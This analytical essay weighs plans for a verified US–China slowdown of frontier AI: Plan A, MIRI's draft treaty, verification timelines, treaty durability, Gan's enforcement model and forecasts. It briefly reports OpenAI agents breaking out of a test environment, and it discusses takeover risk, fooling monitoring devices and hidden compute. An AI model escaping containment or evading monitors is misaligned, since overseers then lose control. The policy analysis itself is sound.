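Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. If smuggling can supply that much of a country's compute, accounting for 99% of the world's chips seems optimistic.

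The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A. Smugglers hide chips from American officials, but the Chinese government could still declare many of them under a deal. World compute would also be much larger by 2029. Hamamoto reports that companies would have to account for any holding above 0.001% of world compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 280 million. If all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents stayed hidden until then, they would make up about 0.2% of that total. The 1% estimate is therefore plausible if smuggling stops growing as fast as the industry, and Plan A relies on tighter enforcement before 2029 to achieve that.

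The second estimate, one to two years for the verification technology, also comes from Alexander. He knows the field partly because he has recommended grants to organisations building the equipment, which may also make him more hopeful than most. The Oxford study examined what countries could do after five years of serious effort. Plan A needs less than that in its first year, because the devices only have to show that nobody is training, and inspectors can check in person. The difficulty of getting two rival governments to trust the same device is hard to estimate, but cost doesn't seem to be the obstacle. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and verification would add 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre.

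The third estimate is that a country that hid 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. In the scenario's version of an unrestrained race, companies get from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, and the difference is mainly due to compute. Suppose a leading company has 20% of the world's compute and a hidden project has 1%. If research speed were proportional to compute, the hidden project would need twenty years to do what the company does in one. The true figure might be a good deal lower, because research speed isn't proportional to compute and the hidden project could read all the research that everyone else has to publish. The team says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing and that it is still very uncertain.

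### What Plan A's authors think will happen instead

Plan A comes with descriptions of the alternatives. Lifland, one of its authors, has estimated how each would turn out if a US government tried it starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the authors.

| Course | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
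|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, a verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of China's AI programme | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation without a deal | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| The leading lab slows down by itself | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| A race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

According to Hamamoto, Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A beats the others in the table. All five authors think the race is the most likely course. Lifland estimates that even Plan A, which they recommend, leaves more than a one-in-four chance of losing control. Plan A is therefore poor evidence that governments will have workable rules by 2030, because the people who wrote it mostly expect the opposite.

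### MIRI's draft agreement

Aaron Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft in November 2025. Scher also co-wrote the 2024 estimates of how long verification would take. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids dangerous AI development until somebody knows how to do it safely, but people could keep using today's models.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the limit rules out every new frontier model. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and let the coalition monitor it. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, which includes much of the work on more efficient algorithms.

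Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into force today. They acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist yet. They also provide commentary on each article, steps that various actors could take now, and a version that governments could phase in.

The plans don't give a date for when the political will would appear, which a forecaster needs. Even after it appeared, by Scher's own earlier estimates, a register of chips would take up to a year and tamper-proof devices two to five. The draft's very low registration threshold would also be hard to enforce. Satellites reliably find data centres with about 10,000 chips, roughly 600 times as many as the draft lets anyone keep unregistered. Sixteen chips fit in an ordinary room, so the coalition would have to find small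 clusters through sales records, informants and intelligence work.

Plan A describes something similar, called Plan S for shutdown, and says it might be better than Plan A. It still recommends Plan A because it expects a shutdown agreement to collapse within a decade or so, with less alignment research done in the meantime. MIRI's Nate Soares, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, has the opposite worry, that people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. But he thinks trying Plan A might turn up evidence frightening enough to make leaders switch to a shutdown.

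Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, claims that governments can prevent superintelligence with the statecraft they already have. The history of arms control partly supports him. Governments know how to negotiate limits, control exports, send inspectors and punish violators, and they could count chips and visit data centres with existing methods. But those tools were available throughout the INF talks and achieved little until the Soviet leadership changed its mind. Their successes also involved missiles and uranium, and no government has much experience of confirming what a rival's computers are calculating or of stopping scientists in another country from pursuing an idea.

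### What each plan takes for granted

In the next table, "evidence" means somebody has measured or done something comparable, "judgment" means informed people estimate it, and "stipulated" means the writers assume it. Alexander openly acknowledges the biggest stipulation, which is that the scenario makes America wise "by narrative fiat" while every other country has to behave believably.

| Plan | Assumption | Basis | Main doubt |
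|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | US presidents seek a deal in 2029 and make good decisions until 2040 | Stipulated | This covers at least three presidential terms |
| Plan A | China accepts | Judgment | China may expect to catch up anyway |
| Plan A | Inspectors can account for about 99% of compute | Part evidence, part judgment | Few companies make the chips, but smugglers move a lot of them |
| Plan A | Verification equipment takes 1–2 years | Judgment | Prototypes are at an early stage |
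| Plan A | Hidden chips aren't decisive for over a decade | Judgment | Better algorithms could shorten this |
| Plan A | Guarded data centres can hold expert-level AI | Judgment | OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July |
| Plan A | Governments settle their disputes sensibly | Stipulated | The plan has no procedure for it |
| MIRI's draft | Political will appears | Stipulated | Neither government has adopted the draft |
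| MIRI's draft | Tracking chips can enforce the training limit | Part evidence, part judgment | Small clusters are easy to hide |
| MIRI's draft | Governments can stop dangerous research | Judgment | Ideas need no large building |
| Miotti's claim | Existing statecraft is enough | Part evidence, part judgment | Earlier agreements took years and didn't cover software |

Both detailed plans assume that their first step, a political decision, happens. Better estimates of chip tracking would improve a forecast of what follows that decision, but not a forecast of whether anyone will make it.

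Compulsory publication would be unpopular with the industry. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team's answer to one of its critics, says it would dramatically cut AI companies' profits compared with a race. In the same reply, the team regrets that the scenario blurs description and recommendation, and calls this an inherent difficulty of the format. To tell the two apart, readers can use a supplement that sorts the hopeful parts from the realistic ones.

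### Why a country would keep complying

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give that country a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also disputes the claim that the deal needs no trust, because each side would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the bodies that settle disputes, and the other side not to use inspections for spying.

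Plan A relies on a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country could easily reach its rival's sites. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Nobody would have to die, and a government that left the deal would lose most of the compute it had gained under it. The group's September summary for policymakers calls for a simpler measure, self-destruct switches on data centres.

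This gives both countries a reason to comply, but it may also put them off signing. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn points out that each government would be putting its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival to avoid a still uncertain danger. If China came to depend less on AI chips than America did, it could gain by setting off the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. An erratic president might set it off by mistake. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas experts would have to argue about whether a rival's AI was about to get out of control.

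The plan also rewards countries for staying in. It assumes growth so fast that every country benefits, with the American economy expanding by about 50% in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, seriously doubts that this is realistic and notes that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. Perhaps it would, but with smaller rewards, the deal would depend more on the threat to keep countries in.

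### Who decides what is too dangerous

1a3orn's main complaint is that the deal in Plan A is incomplete. The plan explains in detail how countries would see one another's research and how they could destroy one another's data centres, but not how they would decide which research to allow.

In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. This would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine any safety assessment that regulators made before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, and American ones want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

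That seems a realistic enough guess about how such a dispute might go, but it is a thin design for an agreement, because countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling every question by force of will. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and suspects that it lacks a procedure for settling disputes because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If other countries held the deciding vote, both might reject the result.

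One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the right choice. The author argued that publishing research and being able to destroy compute would improve on the present situation even if governments improvised case by case, and said the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. This is a fair defence of Plan A as better than no deal, but it doesn't really answer 1a3orn's concern that governments wouldn't sign without the missing procedure, as 1a3orn said in response.

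They also disagreed about whether China would want a deal. The AI Futures Project expects China to welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. 1a3orn isn't convinced that China is losing or would think it was, since it leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and its AI models are only about eight months behind. The author who replied conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but thought the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This matches the bargaining table in the section on the US and China, where the country that is behind gains most from a tie, though that incentive doesn't help if both countries expect to win.

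Others object to the power that Plan A would give governments. Devices that check what data centres are doing could also let officials read what people ask their AI systems. Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, compares the plan to central planning. The team replies that the plan has no central planner, that the US government can already look inside data centres, and that publishing research would let the public watch the officials. It also says the plan would work with more private use of AI than the scenario allows. These replies don't show whether voters would support the plan, and a democratic government would need their support to keep the deal going until 2040.

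### Whether better algorithms would escape the limits

Both plans begin with chips because chips are hard to hide. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they published it, controlling data centres would no longer help. The commenter would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and make sharing the results more widely a serious crime.

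Plan A's defenders reply that the countries in the scenario do slow down work on algorithms and get most of their progress from additional chips. Another commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but gives no source. One author was open to tighter restrictions but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy could also make cheating easier. If only the two governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

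MIRI's draft addresses the problem more directly by banning the research. The ban would be hard to check, because a few people running small experiments may be able to develop an important idea. But even a partly effective ban would keep each limit on compute useful for longer.

The AI Futures Project can't fix this weakness without making another one worse, because it would have to accept faster progress in whatever it chose not to limit. The scenario holds back algorithms and lets compute grow, so the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 200 times the total implied for the start of the deal. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls this stock of chips "dry tinder" for a renewed race, the danger the destruction scheme is meant to remove. A reader of the announcement would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which might gain 15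 to 30 years. An author replied that this version could compete with Plan A.

### Whether 2029 is early enough

In the scenario, companies would automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened, so the deal starts about a year before it is needed. Plan A's lead author thinks hidden projects are manageable with that head start, but would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI was already doing the research. Some of the group's own forecasts are now earlier than the scenario. In September, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. In November, the forecasters behind the group's latest timelines update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If AI research is automated by either date, a deal in 2029 would come after AI was already doing the research.

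That makes the group's newer idea of starting with domestic rules more important. Hamamoto lists four options the group published in August: a temporary pause in improving frontier models, minimum shares of compute for customers (say 70%) and for openly published safety work (say 25%), a ban on using the newest models for AI research until, for example, nine months after training, and a maximum risk level that outside assessors would enforce. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading labs use around half their compute for AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly.

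None of these measures needs China's consent, though they do need American legislation or executive action.

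## How long an agreement would stay enforceable

A limit that works when governments adopt it may stop working later, whether it is an American law or a deal with China. A new leader may abandon it. Researchers may find ways to build dangerous AI on clusters too small for inspectors to notice. If chips keep accumulating while development is paused, a country that cheats will need less and less time to get ahead. A forecaster should therefore estimate when a limit would fail as well as when it would start.

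### How long arms agreements have lasted

New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years. In February 2021 the two governments extended it for five more. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Inspectors visited bases during only the first nine of those fifteen years. Their visits stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed.

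The Iran nuclear deal, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, held for a much shorter time. Negotiators concluded it on 14 July 2015, and it took effect on 16 January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019 and cut back inspectors' access in February 2021.

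The next table adds three older agreements: the INF Treaty; the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences; and START I, which New START replaced.

| Agreement | Took effect | How it ended | Years | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 | US withdrew, June 2002 | 29.7 | None |
| INF Treaty | June 1988 | US withdrew, August 2019 | 31.2 | 13 years |
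| START I | December 1994 | Expired, December 2009 | 15.0 | About 15 years |
| New START | February 2011 | Expired, February 2026 | 15.0 | 9 years |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 | US withdrew, May 2018 | 2.3 | 5 years of fuller access |

Of the five agreements, the four that lasted at least fifteen years were treaties that the US Senate had approved. President Obama made the fifth, the Iran deal, without a Senate vote, and his successor dropped it. An AI deal that a president made without the Senate would be more like the Iran deal, though five cases are too few to prove that an agreement's form decides how long it lasts.

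*Introducing Plan A* uses New START and the Iran deal to argue that governments should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. The table supports this if the agreement is a treaty. Unlike missiles, though, the means of building dangerous AI will probably become easier to hide every year.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on compute

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The Institute for Progress thinks the compute needed may now be falling at least tenfold a year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100 chips to train today. The table shows how many chips it would take later at each rate, if the training run took the same amount of time.

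| Years from now | Halving every eight months | Falling tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 35,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4,400 | 100 |
| 5 | 550 | 1 |
| 8 | 24 | Less than 1 |

At the slower rate, the training run would fit in a site too small for satellites to find reliably (fewer than about 10,000 chips) after 27 months. After a little over eight years, it would fit on 16 chips, the number MIRI's draft lets people keep unregistered. At the faster rate, these times would be a year and a little under four years.

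A cap on the size of training runs weakens in the same way. After five years at the slower rate, a run just within the limit in MIRI's draft could produce a model as capable as one that would take 180 times as many operations to train today. That is about nine times as many as were used to train GPT-4. Governments would have to halve the cap every eight months to keep its effect constant.

The table probably overstates the danger from small sites. Nobody expects one chip to train a frontier model in 2031, so the tenfold rate can't continue that long. An agreement would also slow research on algorithms, since companies test new ones on large numbers of chips. And many improvements help much less at a small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small models and surveyed others. Together these explained less than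 a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, while earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the difference came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, so a hidden project with little compute would benefit less from them.

Even so, the trend limits how long inspections can work. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once people can train a dangerous AI on the hardware of a university laboratory, no deal between rivals can be cheat-proof, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

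Ordinary electronics might also become a problem. At current growth rates, consumer hardware will have about twice today's total computing power by the mid-2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A suggests that if production were heading for that level, governments might need to introduce tradable production quotas or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

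### Gan's agreement clock

A small hidden project benefits most from better algorithms, while a country that secretly restarts its whole national programme benefits more from additional chips. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the second kind of cheating.

In the main example, two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan defines the follower's response window as this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the example, the restart time is zero, so the leader initially has 12 months to discover that the follower has secretly restarted.

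Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed doubles whenever compute quadruples, so research could run twice as fast after a year. The leader's visible advantage stays the same, but the follower could erase it in 8.61 months after one year of the pause and in 5.74 months after two.

Whether a country cheats depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts too, and both are back to 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance *p* of getting caught in time is high enough to satisfy

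3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* = 2.5,

which gives *p* = 32%.

Inspectors have to reach that 32% within the response window, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. If they would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To make this 32%, *m* has to be 0.383/*w*. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27*m*. Each gains 1.5 from the agreement, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0, and won't pay more than that for monitoring. The agreement can therefore hold only while

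27 × 0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5,

or while the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement | Can it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

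### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own secret advance also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
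| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on its ideas | Never |

Shared safety research keeps the agreement enforceable for longer by making it more valuable. In Gan's simulations, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader, and inspectors verify this, the chance of a catastrophe falls by about a third over a 36-month pause followed by renewed development. Gan applies that reduction to the 10% risk assumed in the payoffs. This raises the value of keeping the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. They can then manage with a window of 5.44 months, which is available until month 25.5.

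Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect. The calculated failure date becomes month 31.8, but the agreement doesn't fail then, because the follower needs more time to catch up than is left in the 36-month pause. The leader will restart on schedule before the follower can overtake it, so the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months, which is more than they have even on the first day.

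These results add to the case for developing inspection equipment early. The last row is less encouraging, because a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. If China narrows the gap in chips before signing an agreement, the agreement will need either much cheaper monitoring or a larger gain for both sides.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan, the model's sole author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft, and checked the output. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The monitoring cost of 27 isn't an estimate either. The figure of 18.9 months therefore follows from assumptions and shouldn't be used in a forecast as the expected life of an agreement.

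A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is also a low standard. It would deter a country that cares only about its average payoff, but 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed. Governments would probably want better protection. On Gan's numbers, even a 50% chance would reduce each country's payoff by 1.56 at the start of the pause, slightly more than the 1.5 it gains, so no country would sign.

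Gan also replaced the assumed risks with those from the simulations, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. If the chance of catastrophe is 28% instead, the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

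Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, at month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower in the model only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for sabotage.

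The finding that the response window shrinks is more believable than the dates, because it holds in every version Gan tried that began with a window. The window shrinks even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, so a government that watched only that gap would think it still had as much time to react as when it signed the agreement.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's pause lasts from 2035 to 2040, about three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months. The two aren't directly comparable, partly because Plan A slows the growth of compute before its pause begins. Gan's agreement fails after compute has grown roughly ninefold. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes AI Futures Project figures in which compute grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034. At those rates, ninefold growth would take three to nine and a half years, so by this very rough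 measure a five-year pause might be possible.

The bigger problem is the compute that accumulates before the pause. In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. At that rate, a process that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Plan A also makes companies publish their research and lets other countries catch up, so the rivals would be nearly equal, which is when Gan finds an agreement hardest to maintain.

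Plan A proposes continuous monitoring by devices that are supposed to report forbidden training almost at once, whereas Gan's inspectors may take many months to discover it. Two weeks may be enough if the devices work. But if an attacker with millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws can fool the devices for a few days, inspectors might discover the breach too late.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A lets compute grow because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects, as one of the plan's authors explains in *Additional research for Plan A*. Adding monitored chips makes a hidden cluster a smaller share of the total, but it also increases what a government could do if it openly broke the deal and used its monitored data centres. The same author acknowledges that a version of Plan A that limited compute instead would be easier to enforce.

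### Making new data centres destroyable

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the growth in compute, provided governments prepare for the deal to break down. Under the destruction scheme described earlier, the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running, so the rival could switch them off without an attack.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought article, doubts that this would work. A country that broke the deal could copy its best models to a safe place before losing its data centres, and it might have secretly disabled the switches. Even a rival that could respond in time might not want to. If the United States cheated, China could cut off the American data centres, but the United States would then do the same to China's, and both would have only the older chips they had kept in storage. China would go from half as much compute as the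 United States to a tenth, so if it cared mainly about winning, it would do better to race.

The threat is believable only if leaders fear uncontrolled AI more than they fear losing. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the country that cheated could rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s in the scenario, these would make up most of the physical economy, so the threat would become less believable as the stock of chips became more dangerous. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies, and nobody yet has a test that could show such a system was reliable enough.

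Self-destruct switches on a limited number of data centres seem more practical, especially in the first years of a deal, when giving up those data centres would be a smaller loss. The switches would reduce the damage if the deal collapsed, but they might not prevent a collapse.

### Limiting the chips instead

Davidson leans towards halting the construction of new chips and factories and letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze would keep it from shrinking further. A freeze would also be easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips later if improving AI through algorithms proved too risky, but they would find it very hard to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of data centres.

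But this would make the problem of small hidden clusters worse, since algorithms leak. Davidson suggests tighter security and favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale or on specialised chips. AI systems that improve through new algorithms may also be harder to supervise, because their reasoning may no longer be in readable text. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

Governments could adjust the rules as the technology changed. Gan suggests a standard of detection that gets stricter over time, or an earlier date for restarting development. An agreement could also lower its limit on training runs every year unless both countries voted to keep it the same. Agreeing on this schedule at the start would probably be easier than renegotiating the limit each time, but only if the original estimate of algorithmic progress was about right.

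A fixed end date would help keep governments from relying on inspections that no longer work, but it might also lead a government to leave early. The Iran deal's main limits on enrichment were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, and Trump gave that as one of his reasons for leaving the deal after two years.

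## Putting the steps together into a forecast

A forecast of when governance could work has to combine estimates of when governments will agree, when inspectors will be able to check compliance, whether the institutions will do their job, and when the world will need the rules. Most published forecasts cover only the first.

### What forecasters expect

In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Two older questions on the site are about whether both countries will sign, or be party to, any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development.

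| What the US and China do | Date of forecast | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Sign a treaty | October 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Are party to a treaty | October 2024 | – | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Are party to a treaty | July 2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Are party to a treaty | October 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |

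Forecasts on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* fell a lot during 2025, but so few people took part that a handful of newcomers could have caused the drop. Forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) moved less.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In December 2024, 69 people answering Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) put the chance of such an agency existing before 2030 at 50%. That is more than twice the chance of a US–China treaty by the same date, although an agency like the IAEA would be of little use without those two countries. In mid-2026, about 90 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* put the chance at between 35% and 49%. That organisation would need only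 three members of the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* comes closer to workable governance because it requires serious enforcement. In March 2026, its traders gave a 23% chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033. But the market had only nine traders, and their figure is nearly as high as the Metaculus forecast for any treaty by 2035.

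The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Respondents forecast the state of international AI governance in 2035 on a scale where 100 means all major countries follow common, enforced rules. The median forecast was 29, and more than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50. Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep pace with AI.

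The Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, listed seven events and asked experts how much each would change their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70% thought that a serious AI accident, or a binding treaty, would make governance more coherent. The Council's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports the best-known result, that more than 70% called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But the questionnaire didn't ask which trigger was most likely, and someone could believe that an accident would make governance more coherent while still thinking a useful accident unlikely.

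Brandt and Segal acknowledge that the respondents also weren't a representative sample of any population. Of those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America, 41% were 65 or older, and only 39% considered themselves familiar with the technical side of AI.

The survey included almost exactly the question that matters here: how likely it was that a binding treaty on frontier AI, with verification or enforcement comparable to IAEA safeguards, would be in force by 2035. Brandt and Segal's written account of the results gives no figure for this question.

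The treaty forecasts and the CFR survey all came before the attack on Hugging Face and the start of the US–China dialogue. A forecaster who thinks those events made an agreement more likely should start somewhat higher.

### Why a treaty forecast is an upper bound

If there is a 25% chance that both countries will be party to an AI treaty by 2035, there is at most a 25% chance that treaty-based governance will work by then.

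It is probably well below that, because weak treaties count too. A treaty that only required governments to exchange incident reports might qualify as one that "monitors" AI development. November's understanding on human control of military AI shows how little an agreement can contain. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major.

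A well-drafted treaty can also fail because countries don't enforce it consistently at home. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, describes Chinese enforcement as coming in campaigns that follow state or party priorities. Regulators who can't apply national law consistently would have trouble applying a treaty. The essay doesn't present this as fatal, and American enforcement has its own problem, since each new president can change it.

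The upper bound doesn't apply to governance without a treaty, such as a less formal deal between governments or similar laws that each passes separately. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the US–China dialogue will take at least one to two years and won't end in a single arms-control treaty. In China alone, at least eight ministries, agencies and armed services have a stake in the subject, and none has clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI. Several American agencies are competing for the same role. A forecast limited to treaties would miss whatever these bodies agree on by other means.

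### When a treaty would start to work

A treaty starts to work only once it has taken effect, inspectors can verify compliance, and institutions can act on what the inspectors find. The date to forecast is therefore when the last of these three conditions is met.

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty in January 2030. The table shows when verification would be ready if it took five years, the period considered in the Oxford study, or two years, which optimists believe is enough.

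| Time needed for verification | Work begins in January 2027 | Work begins at signature |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | January 2032 | January 2035 |
| Two years | Already finished at signature | January 2032 |

Starting early saves three years if the work takes five, but only two if the work takes two, because the equipment would then be ready before the treaty.

Some of the work needs both governments, so calling it "already finished" overstates the progress. Ratification would also take a year or so at the usual pace.

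The institutions could easily be the last part to be ready. Inspectors under the INF Treaty began work seven months after it was signed, but the Chemical Weapons Convention needed four years of preparation. If an AI inspectorate also took four years after signing, the treaty would start to work in January 2034 in three of the four cases in the table, and in January 2035 in the slowest. Finishing the equipment sooner wouldn't bring those dates forward unless governments also began recruiting sooner.

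### Multiplying the probabilities

A forecaster can turn these dates into a probability by multiplying the chance that a treaty is signed by the deadline, the chance that such a treaty was signed early enough for verification to be ready, and the chance that the institutions work.

The Metaculus forecast of October 2025 puts the chance of the first step at 16% by January 2030 and 25% by January 2035. Estimates for dates in between assume that the chance rises evenly from zero in January 2027 to 16% in January 2030, and then evenly to 25% in January 2035. That gives 11% by January 2029, close to the 9% that a larger group gave for an agreement to limit AI.

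If the deadline is January 2035 and verification takes five years from the day the countries join, they have to join by January 2030. The chance of a treaty is 25%, and the chance of one before that date is 16%, so if there is a treaty, the chance that it comes early enough is 64%.

The third number is mostly a guess. Six of the eight agreements in the earlier table reached some form of working verification. AI is harder to inspect, though, and the Metaculus question includes weak treaties, so the calculation uses 50%. The result is

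25% × 64% × 50% = 8%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other deadlines. On Kokotajlo's forecast, companies will probably have automated AI research by January 2029. January 2033 is close to the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, which in June 2026 was February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041.

| When the world needs the rules | Five years, from joining | Two years, from joining | Five years, from January 2027 | Two years, from January 2027 |
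|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| January 2033 | 3% | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| January 2035 | 8% | 11% | 13% | 13% |

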